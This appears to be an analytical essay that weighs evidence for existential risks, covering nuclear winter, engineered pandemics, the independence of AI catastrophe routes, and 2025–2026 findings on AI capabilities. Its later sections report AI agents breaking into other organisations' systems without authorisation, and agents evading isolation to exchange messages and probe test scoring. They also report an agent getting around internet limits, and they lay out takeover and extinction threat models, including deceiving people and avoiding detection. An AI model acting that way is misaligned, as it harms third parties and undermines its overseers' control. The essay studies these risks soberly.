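The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025), an independent review that Congress requested, traces the effects of nuclear war from the explosions, through fires, smoke and climate, to harvests and society. Each step adds uncertainty. The committee found the largest gaps in knowledge of what would burn in a modern city and how much soot it would produce, and in the ability to predict how governments, markets and ordinary people would respond to the shock.

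The committee ran no models, and its task did not include radioactive fallout. It proposed four war scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warheads. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than the world now has. Some also assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. Even the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled involves about 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as in the committee's largest scenario. The committee asked for different research groups to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for years. It did not conclude that nuclear winter is unlikely.

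Like Carlsmith's argument about AI, this part of the case for putting nuclear war first therefore depends on several steps all happening. The evidence for the early steps is much better, because people have built the weapons and used them on cities. Physicists can also check parts of the smoke model against large wildfires, and volcanoes provide a rough guide to sudden cooling. But the prediction of a famine that kills billions relies on models that nobody has been able to test as a whole.

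### From most people to everyone

If Xia and colleagues are right about the largest war they modeled, about a billion people would still be alive two years later, and food production would be starting to recover. *Extinction of the human species* argues that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

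A nuclear war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, as in Greaves's example. Europe's recovery from the Black Death gives some reason for optimism, but the plague left Europe's farmland and climate intact, whereas a nuclear war could damage both and devastate neighbouring regions too. Predicting how a billion hungry people would manage depends on judgement, as does predicting what a misaligned AI would do with its power.

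Natural diseases are also limited as a cause of extinction because one that kills quickly gives its hosts less time to infect others, and some people are nearly always resistant or out of reach. Those who worry about extinction from disease mostly worry about pathogens designed to avoid such limits. Recent research gives them some reason to. In 2011, two laboratories altered a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror bacteria", built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and few natural predators could digest them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody has made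 one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

AI might make some of this work easier, but an engineered pandemic capable of killing everyone is as unprecedented as an AI takeover. Biologists know far more about how infections work than anyone knows about the goals of future AI systems, so the argument starts from better-established facts. But an attacker would have to want to kill everyone, make a pathogen that could do it, and get it past every quarantine and into every isolated community. The 395 historical epidemics provide very little evidence about any of those steps.

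Thorstad doubts that the risk of extinction from disease is as high as many effective altruists think, but he had trouble finding out what their case for it was. When he asked senior people in the movement, including some who work on biosecurity, they told him that the details were too dangerous to share. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent assessment, and they refused that too.

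Secrecy could be sensible here, since publishing a recipe for a plague would be reckless. If people would keep quiet whether their evidence was strong or weak, their silence shouldn't move anyone's estimate in either direction, so it gives outsiders no reason to adopt a high one. Refusing to let a government agency assess the evidence in private is harder to defend. Some people on the other side don't claim to offer proof. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, by someone at an organisation that works to prevent such disasters, aims to explain its author's worldview rather than to persuade sceptics.

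Surveys don't help much either. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes one whose participants included 12 graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. After revising their answers, these students gave an engineered pandemic a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because extinction is also a catastrophe. The post sensibly advises against basing any view on so few people, who had not finished their training and were already worried about existential risks.

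Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the estimates for ordinary pandemics. A person can agree with him about extinction and still think that another pandemic like the one in 1918 is among the most serious dangers of the century. But someone ranking existential risks by the strength of the evidence can't use the deaths from past pandemics to justify placing engineered ones higher.

### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

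For natural dangers, there is one piece of evidence that bears directly on extinction, which is that humans are still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use it to limit the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and any natural danger we don't know about. If the risk of extinction is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is

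P(survival) = e^(−μt).

Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% per century), our chance of lasting that long would have been only about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year (0.1% per century), the chance would have been 10%, so they think the true rate is probably lower than that. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

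An obvious objection is that only survivors can look back on their survival. If a million intelligent species had faced terrible odds, the few that escaped would each see an unbroken record and might think themselves safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that such survivors would usually see a short record. If species typically lasted only 1,000 years, most of those that developed science would have done so unusually early, within about 1,000 years. Our record is 200 times as long, which would be very surprising if the risk were that high.

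The reply fails if developing science always takes close to 200,000 years, because then any species able to study its past must have survived about that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a strict timetable is implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. In their simplest model of the bias, correcting for it less than doubles the limits.

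The argument only works for dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Natural disease is a borderline case, because a virus that once would have died out in a single valley can now cross an ocean in a day. The record is still of some use here, because anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year has to believe that modern life has made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the highest of these limits (1 in 14,000) allows, or 870 times as dangerous as the lowest (1 in 870,000).

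For nuclear weapons, the same reasoning can draw on only about 80 years of experience. The standard that rules out natural risks above 1 in 87,000 a year rules out nuclear extinction risks only above about 2.8% a year, and the stricter standard only those above 16%. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens, and there is none for superhuman AI. Our long survival is therefore not evidence that new technologies are either safe or dangerous.

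Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They take President Kennedy's judgement that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk in 1962 would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. Kennedy was judging a real crisis, but the one in a thousand is an assumption about something nobody has seen. Their result depends on that assumption as much as the AI total depends on the 4%.

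## Do the AI routes stand or fall together?

The 18.5% total for five AI routes at 4% each assumes that the routes are independent. If all five depend on the same claim about the future and that claim is wrong, none of them would lead to catastrophe. Until we know what the routes share, we can say only that the total is between 4% and 20%.

### What each route needs

Accounts of AI catastrophe often assume that AI becomes powerful enough, that people deploy it widely, and that society responds inadequately. The table shows how these three premises apply to each of the five routes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list.

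| Route | Must AI become very powerful? | Must people deploy it widely? | Which response has to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | Yes | No, one system could be enough | Detecting and containing the system |
| Misuse of aligned AGI | Yes | No, one group could be enough | Stopping the people who control it |
| Preventive war | No, a state only has to expect it | No | Diplomacy and deterrence |
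| Accumulation | No | Yes | Repairing the damage between shocks |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AI | Yes | Yes | Keeping people in charge of important decisions |

A proof that AI can never become very powerful would rule out three of the routes. Accumulation would remain possible, as Vredenburgh pointed out, and so would a preventive war, since a government can attack a rival over a technology that would never have worked. Suppose that very powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving, and that if it does, each of the three routes that need it has an independent 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. Suppose also that the other two routes have a 4% chance each, independent of everything else. The chance of catastrophe by at least one route is then 16.8%. The proof would lower it to 7.8%, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are partly right that their hypotheses rest on different assumptions.

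All five routes require society's response to fail, but that is true of any preventable disaster, so it doesn't link them. They are linked if one weakness would make several responses fail. Preventing a war over AGI might depend on diplomats and containing a rogue system on engineers, so one group could fail while the other succeeds. But a government that can't regulate AI companies might be unable to stop misuse, accumulation or gradual takeover.

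Sienicki and Sienicki find a similar overlap with a different list. They name factors to investigate for each of four pathways: misaligned systems acting on their own, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. Capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards appear in all four. Autonomy, persistence and strategic competence appear only for misaligned systems, though they warn that leaving a factor out doesn't prove it irrelevant. They also don't assume the pathways are independent, because competition can weaken safeguards and a badly run organisation can give a system more access than it should have.

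Some routes depend on opposite premises. Takeover by a misaligned AGI requires alignment to fail, while misuse of an aligned AGI requires it to succeed. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving, alignment is then equally likely to succeed or fail, and disaster follows 40% of the time in either case. Each route has a 4% chance, and because they can't both happen, their chances add up to 8%, even though both need AGI. This assumes a single AGI. With several, some could be aligned and others not.

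### Three totals from the same list

Now suppose that all five routes need the same condition, and that they are independent once it holds. Then

total = P(condition) × [1 − (1 − r)⁵],

where r is the chance of each route if the condition holds. A condition with a 20% chance, followed by a 20% chance for each route, gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 13.4%. A condition with a 5% chance, followed by an 80% chance for each route, gives 0.05 × (1 − 0.2⁵), or 5%. Each route still has a 4% chance overall, so someone who studied the routes one at a time couldn't tell these cases from independence.

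| How the routes are related | Total for five routes | Total for ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | 33.5% |
| All need a condition with a 20% chance | 13.4% | 17.9% |
| All need a condition with a 5% chance | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Doubling the number of routes adds 15 percentage points to the total probability if the routes are independent, but almost nothing if they all need the same condition, which has a 5% chance of being met. The total can never exceed the probability of a condition that every route needs. A critic who hears of five more routes should therefore ask what they require before changing any estimate.

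A low total that depends on one condition can also rise suddenly. If the condition with a 20% chance turned out to hold, the total would jump from 13.4% to 67%. For the condition with a 5% chance, the jump would be from 5% to more than 99.9%. Someone who feels safe because every route needs the same unlikely breakthrough should watch closely for it.

People disagree about whether the AI routes all depend on one condition. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, the main reason to worry about AI was still "foom", a nickname for an intelligence explosion through self-improvement. If he was right, evidence against such an explosion would remove most of the case for worrying about AI. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gave other reasons in reply.

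### Ngo's question to Dai

Richard Ngo and Wei Dai, both regular writers about AI risk on LessWrong, argued over this problem in the comments on Ngo's post *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Ngo had said an AGI would be safer if it had less of the properties that the main arguments for danger rely on, such as agency and unbounded goals. Dai thought the arguments for AI risk were "highly disjunctive" and most types of AGI were probably unsafe, so making one less agentic wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

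Ngo replied that almost all arguments are bad, especially arguments about the future, which require new concepts. He said most of the arguments Dai had collected hadn't received even one blog post of critical scrutiny. He suspected a halo effect, in which a few well-explored arguments make people too willing to accept the rest. He asked how hard Dai had tried to consider each argument as if the others were false, for example whether it would still be compelling if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was wrong about AI systems that seek influence. Ngo added that the arguments were "not highly disjunctive" if they shared premises.

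Dai answered that he thought he had done this. He took Yudkowsky being wrong to mean that there would be no intelligence explosion, and Christiano being wrong to mean that somebody would succeed in building an AGI that tried to do what people wanted. He had written many of his arguments with the second case in mind. Ngo said this made sense and withdrew his "pointed questions".

That answer covers only one way for Christiano to be wrong. Influence-seeking AI might never appear because developers solve alignment, in which case people could still misuse powerful AI. But it might also never appear because AI progress stalls, and then many of Dai's other arguments would fail too. In the example where all five routes need a condition with a 20% chance, ruling out one route lowers the total from 13.4% to 11.8%, while ruling out the shared condition lowers it to zero. Anyone who uses Ngo's question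 therefore needs to ask why the other arguments are false, as well as whether they are.

Ngo also complained that Dai's list had thirty items, which he took as a sign of low average quality. He was probably referring to Dai's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, which Daniel Kokotajlo later joined as a coauthor to keep it up to date. The list was meant to be complete enough that, if none of its items happened, most of the known existential risk from AI would be gone. Its first entry is too little time or money for safety work, and its second is too little global coordination. Kokotajlo and Dai note that an AI race could cause the shortage of time. Both entries could contribute to several routes, so the list doesn't represent thirty independent chances of disaster, though it can still be a useful checklist.

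### Who has to prove what

Ngo and Dai continued to disagree about the burden of proof. Ngo thought it fell on anyone who proposed a way the world could end. He took Dai to be claiming that AI would be more dangerous than anything before it, even if it did what its users intended, and he thought such a bold claim needed equally thorough support.

Dai didn't find the claim bold. He argued that superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything before it, and that civilisation's ability to damage itself has grown with its power, as the world wars and nuclear weapons show. He compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who thinks nuclear weapons probably won't add much to the risk of global devastation, because such devastation would be unprecedented and nobody wants it. This person worries only that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because that is the best-developed argument for concern.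 Dai admitted the comparison might be uncharitable. He also said his main worry was a future in which humanity survives but good values shape only a small part of the universe, which he thought was a less extraordinary prediction than the end of the world.

The comparison shows that a danger can be real before anyone has worked out the details, but it uses a technology that turned out to be dangerous. A fair test would also include technologies that people feared without good reason. More importantly, Dai's trend supports one general claim rather than each route separately. The claim, which he stated himself, is that making something smarter than humans is dangerous unless we know exactly what we are doing, politically as well as technically. Ngo's distrust of arguments about the future likewise applies to every route at once.

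Much of their disagreement may therefore be about a premise that the routes share. Suppose two people agree that each of five routes has an independent 20% chance of causing catastrophe if Dai's general claim is true, and almost none if it is false. If one gives the claim an 80% chance and the other gives it 5%, their estimates of the total risk are 54% and 3.4%. Arguing about individual routes would do little to narrow that gap.

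The two men also disagreed about what COVID-19 showed about society's ability to respond adequately. Dai thought the pandemic should make people more pessimistic. Ngo said it had made him slightly more optimistic, because several countries were coping well, democracies had shown they could impose lockdowns, and food supplies had held up better than he expected. Dai replied that, to a first approximation, a mediocre response reduces every risk by the same proportion, so a risk that was worth working on before is probably still worth working on. In the example with independent routes, a response that halved each route's 4% risk would lower the total from 18.5% to 9.6%. But the reduction could differ greatly between risks, because people notice a pandemic within weeks but might not notice a gradual loss of control until it was hard to reverse.

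### Estimating each route after the others have failed

Ngo's question suggests a way to calculate a total without assuming independence. Estimate the chance of one route. Then imagine that this route doesn't occur during the whole period, consider the likely reasons, and estimate the next route in the futures that remain. Continue to the end of the list. The formula for independent routes then gives the right total, because each estimate already allows for the earlier ones. The survival-stories model does the same for ways of avoiding disaster. Applying the procedure to the three versions of the example gives these estimates:

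| Estimate, given that no earlier route occurs | Independent routes | Condition with a 20% chance | Condition with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Second route | 4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Third route | 4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Fourth route | 4% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Fifth route | 4% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Total | 18.5% | 13.4% | 5.0% |

The last column drops so sharply because each disaster that doesn't occur is evidence against the condition. If the condition held, the first route would have an 80% chance of occurring, so when it doesn't occur, the condition's probability falls from 5% to about 1%. The second route also has an 80% chance of occurring if the condition holds, so its probability is then about 0.8%.

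The absence of one catastrophe can also raise the estimated chance of another. In the example where AGI is either aligned or misaligned, the absence of a takeover makes it slightly more likely that alignment succeeded, which raises the chance of misuse from 4% to about 4.2%.

To estimate the total, the procedure assumes only that a disaster didn't happen, whereas Ngo asked Dai to imagine that the other arguments were false. A disaster can fail to occur even when the argument for it was sound, because people were careful or lucky. In the example where the condition has a 20% chance of being true, it still has a 17% chance after the first route fails to occur. An estimator who concluded that the condition was false would give the other four routes no chance and arrive at a total of 4% instead of 13.4%. Ngo's question is still a good way to find premises that the arguments share.

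The order of the routes shouldn't affect the total, so an estimator can check the result by working through the list again in reverse. If the total is 12% in one direction and 18% in the other, the estimates are inconsistent, probably because in one direction the estimator forgot to adjust the probability of each route for the assumption that the routes before it hadn't led to disaster.

### Harms that weaken the defences

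The shared factors discussed so far lower the total risk or leave it unchanged, but some writers think AI harms would make each other worse. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, warns against treating different fears about AI as competing scenarios, because versions of many of them could come true at once. He refers to a "polycrisis", in which several crises interact and do more damage together than they would separately.

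The philosopher Adam Bales develops this idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). In his model, AI causes several distinct harms, their interaction makes things much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The harms interact mainly because some of them reduce society's ability to deal with others.

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens governments.
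- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from the damage, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales assumes a world in which nobody dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless goals. His model could therefore hold even if the classic takeover story is wrong, which is a reason to treat the routes as partly separate. But he claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong.

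In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how harms might accumulate. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while fake media and constant surveillance have worn away public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, disinformation obstructs the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

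Real systems do sometimes fail in this way. One failed power station can bring down much of an electricity grid, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. These cases show that failures can spread, but not that AI harms would spread until civilisation collapsed for good. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere, but it is poor evidence that such damage would be permanent. She calls for simulations and for new methods of calculating how small risks combine.

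Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) don't do this calculation either. They combine their four pathways in a formula, but call the function that joins them a placeholder. A second formula includes terms for interactions between factors, but they say nobody has fitted it to data. All three works argue that AI harms could reinforce one another, but none measures how strongly.

### When interaction raises the total

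Interaction between AI routes raises the chance of at least one catastrophe only when it causes a catastrophe in a future that would otherwise have avoided one. Suppose a preventive war makes a later AI takeover more likely. If the war has already destroyed civilisation, the takeover doesn't add to that chance. If the takeover would have happened anyway, the war only changes which disaster comes first. Interaction is most likely to raise the chance through harms that people survive in a weakened state.

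An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI causes serious but survivable harm, such as years of mass unemployment. If that harm doesn't happen, each of the five routes has an independent 4% chance of leading to catastrophe.

| Effect of the earlier harm | Total |
|---|---|
| It makes no difference to the routes | 18.5% |
| It doubles the chance of each route | 23.2% |
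| It alarms people into acting, and halves the chance of each route | 15.8% |
| It doubles the chance of each route, but the 4% estimates already allow for this | 18.3% |

An early harm could lower the total by acting as a warning. Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, but he expects harmful interactions to dominate in the scenarios he studies. Since he chose scenarios that go badly, we can't infer from this which effect is more common.

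The last row shows how easy it is to count an interaction twice. Someone who gives misuse a 4% chance may already have considered terrorists striking a country exhausted by other AI disasters, in which case it would be a mistake to raise that figure because AI harms interact. Once the individual estimates include the interaction, the total is slightly below 18.5%, because the disasters tend to occur together.

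Adding polycrisis to the list as a sixth route could cause the same error. Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control, and an AI takeover. The list already includes gradual loss of control and takeover, and concentration of power overlaps with misuse of AGI. Bales says his model provides no "independent argument for takeover", although it may strengthen the existing ones. The model is better used as a reason to raise the estimates for routes already on the list.

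Earlier harms can also make it harder to recover from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and these harms raise the chance that it is permanent from 10% to 20%, the existential risk from it doubles from 1% to 2%, even though the catastrophe is no more likely to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent losses that occur without such a catastrophe, including a gradual loss of control, as a separate part of the risk.

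Accumulation needs a different calculation, because no single shock is enough to cause the disaster. Suppose AI might cause five severe shocks, each with a 20% chance, and society could absorb any two but would collapse after three. A list of each shock's chance of causing collapse by itself would show five zeros. But if the shocks are independent, the chance of at least three, and therefore of collapse, is 5.8%.

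A shared cause makes collapse much more likely. Suppose all five shocks require a condition that has a 25% chance of occurring, and each shock has an 80% chance if it does. Each shock still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least three rises to 23.6%. Overlap raises the total risk here because collapse requires several shocks in the same future, whereas it lowers the total when any one route is enough for disaster. The result also depends on how many shocks society can absorb, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* leaves setting such thresholds to later work. If society could survive three shocks but not four, the chance of collapse would be 0.7% with independent shocks and 18.4% with the shared cause.

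## How good is the evidence for each AI route?

In 2025 and 2026, people began to test claims about AI that they had previously only argued over. Novices tried laboratory work with and without a chatbot's help, a British government institute measured how well AI can attack computer networks, and two AI companies disclosed that their own systems had broken into other organisations. Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical route to catastrophe into links: AI starts something hazardous, it does real damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and humanity can't recover. Each of the results above bears on only part of a route, and evidence for one link doesn't carry over to the next.

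AI already does harm on a scale smaller than a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data. The paper says risks of this kind affect up to hundreds of thousands of people. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people.

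### Help with making a pathogen

One large experiment has tested whether chatbots could help untrained people make a virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The rest had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

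The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did, and five of the 76 without it. The researchers had assumed much higher success rates when they planned the trial, and experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted much higher rates.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
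| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The planners and forecasters all expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial doesn't support that, but can't rule it out, because so few people finished. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

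Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% in the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks went on, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

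A modest effect could still matter if there are many attackers. In the earlier example of a thousand groups that each have a 0.1% chance of releasing a pathogen, multiplying each group's chance by 1.4 would raise the chance of at least one release from 63% to 75%. But the trial tested participants on separate laboratory tasks, not releases. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so even the nine who finished haven't shown that they could make a virus alone.

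The models tested are also out of date, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The best recent evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

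This is compatible with the trial's results, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't. Models in the trial often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, for instance. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't check its judgement as easily as a published experiment.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing a job, and that this creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His success with chemistry is weak evidence about virology, but the trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet,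 a task that was supposed to depend on hands-on training. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, so some barrier remained.

None of this evidence covers the later steps, such as who would want to release a pathogen, whether it would spread, and whether anyone would survive.

### Attacks on computer networks

Evidence about AI's skill at hacking bears on several routes, because each could involve a cyberattack. Criminals could order an AI to carry one out, a misaligned system could use one to escape, and a large blackout caused by one could be among the shocks in the accumulation route.

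There is good evidence that AI models are getting better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up from earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack that took over an entire corporate network, which no model had done before.

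A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance would give the newer version a lead that large nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is a better sign of progress because no model had solved that simulation before.

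OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a company can't prevent its models from gaining this skill simply by not training them for it.

The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether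 this is the start of a faster trend.

However, the simulated networks had no active defenders. The tests support the claim that AI can take over a poorly defended network without human help, but they don't show that it could do so while security staff were trying to stop it, let alone that it could permanently disable a country's essential services.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. OpenAI rates its own models, so these ratings aren't independent evidence. A company might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers, or play them down to avoid delays. Still, the Critical rating led OpenAI to restrict access to the model's cybersecurity abilities, and it had some reason to avoid doing that.

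Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence that such models are safe. Suppose someone thinks such models are equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a dangerous one would have a 20% chance of causing a visible catastrophe within a few months. A few months without one should then lower their probability of danger only from 50% to 44%.

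### AI agents acting without permission

To take over, a misaligned AI would have to act against its operators' wishes in the real world. Some AIs acted this way in 2026, though on a small scale.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

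According to OpenAI, the attack ended on July 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

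The harm in these cases was mainly unauthorised access to other people's computers. The incidents show that capable systems sometimes exceed their instructions, that hundreds can do so together, and that a leading company may need a week to recognise its own agents' work. They don't show that AI systems seek lasting power or could resist a determined attempt to shut them down. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires systems that seek power in unintended ways and do great damage. The agents gained a little power, through access that nobody had given them, but they didn't do great damage.

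The cases also differ in cause. Anthropic's models were doing misconfigured tests, so they may have attacked real targets while carrying out their assigned task. That looks more like an organisational accident than a system pursuing its own goals. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition of misalignment better, since no developer wants an agent to break into a company to learn about its test.

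In late September, The Next Web reported a more controlled result from the AI Security Institute, which had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that more capable models may be more likely to exceed their instructions, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

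Agents that misbehave openly while they are weak don't fit the prediction that a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, and they give people a chance to respond. OpenAI responded by pausing work with its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. But a system that successfully hid its intentions would not appear in reports of misbehaviour, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how common such systems are.

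### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether AI could kill everyone on Earth. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined three means an AI might use, asking only whether it could succeed, not whether it would want to.

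| Means | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Survivors, even if every warhead in the world exploded |
| Pathogens | Possible, with unknown likelihood | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering (deliberately heating the planet) | A true extinction threat, though the role of AI is unclear | Producing vast amounts of powerful greenhouse gases without anyone noticing |

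Killing the last people is much harder than killing most people. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A disease that killed 99.9999% would still leave about 8,000.

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions:

- it has the objective of causing extinction;
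- it can control the physical systems that create the threat;
- it can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection;
- it can keep running without humans to maintain it.

The last condition is hard to meet, since an AI that kills the people who run power stations also cuts off its own electricity. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that extinction isn't plausible in these scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But the report also considers how a less lethal pathogen could still lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving populations, and a small group of survivors might not withstand the next natural disaster.

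RAND's study is useful because it lists what extinction would require, so other people can check each requirement. It is less useful as reassurance. Its hypothesis is easy to defend because only a conclusive scenario could refute it, yet the team still called geoengineering a potential refutation. Three researchers also can't list everything that a system more capable than they are might try, so finding few ways to cause extinction is weak evidence that there are no others. Their limits don't make extinction likely, since anyone could say the same about any imaginary opponent.

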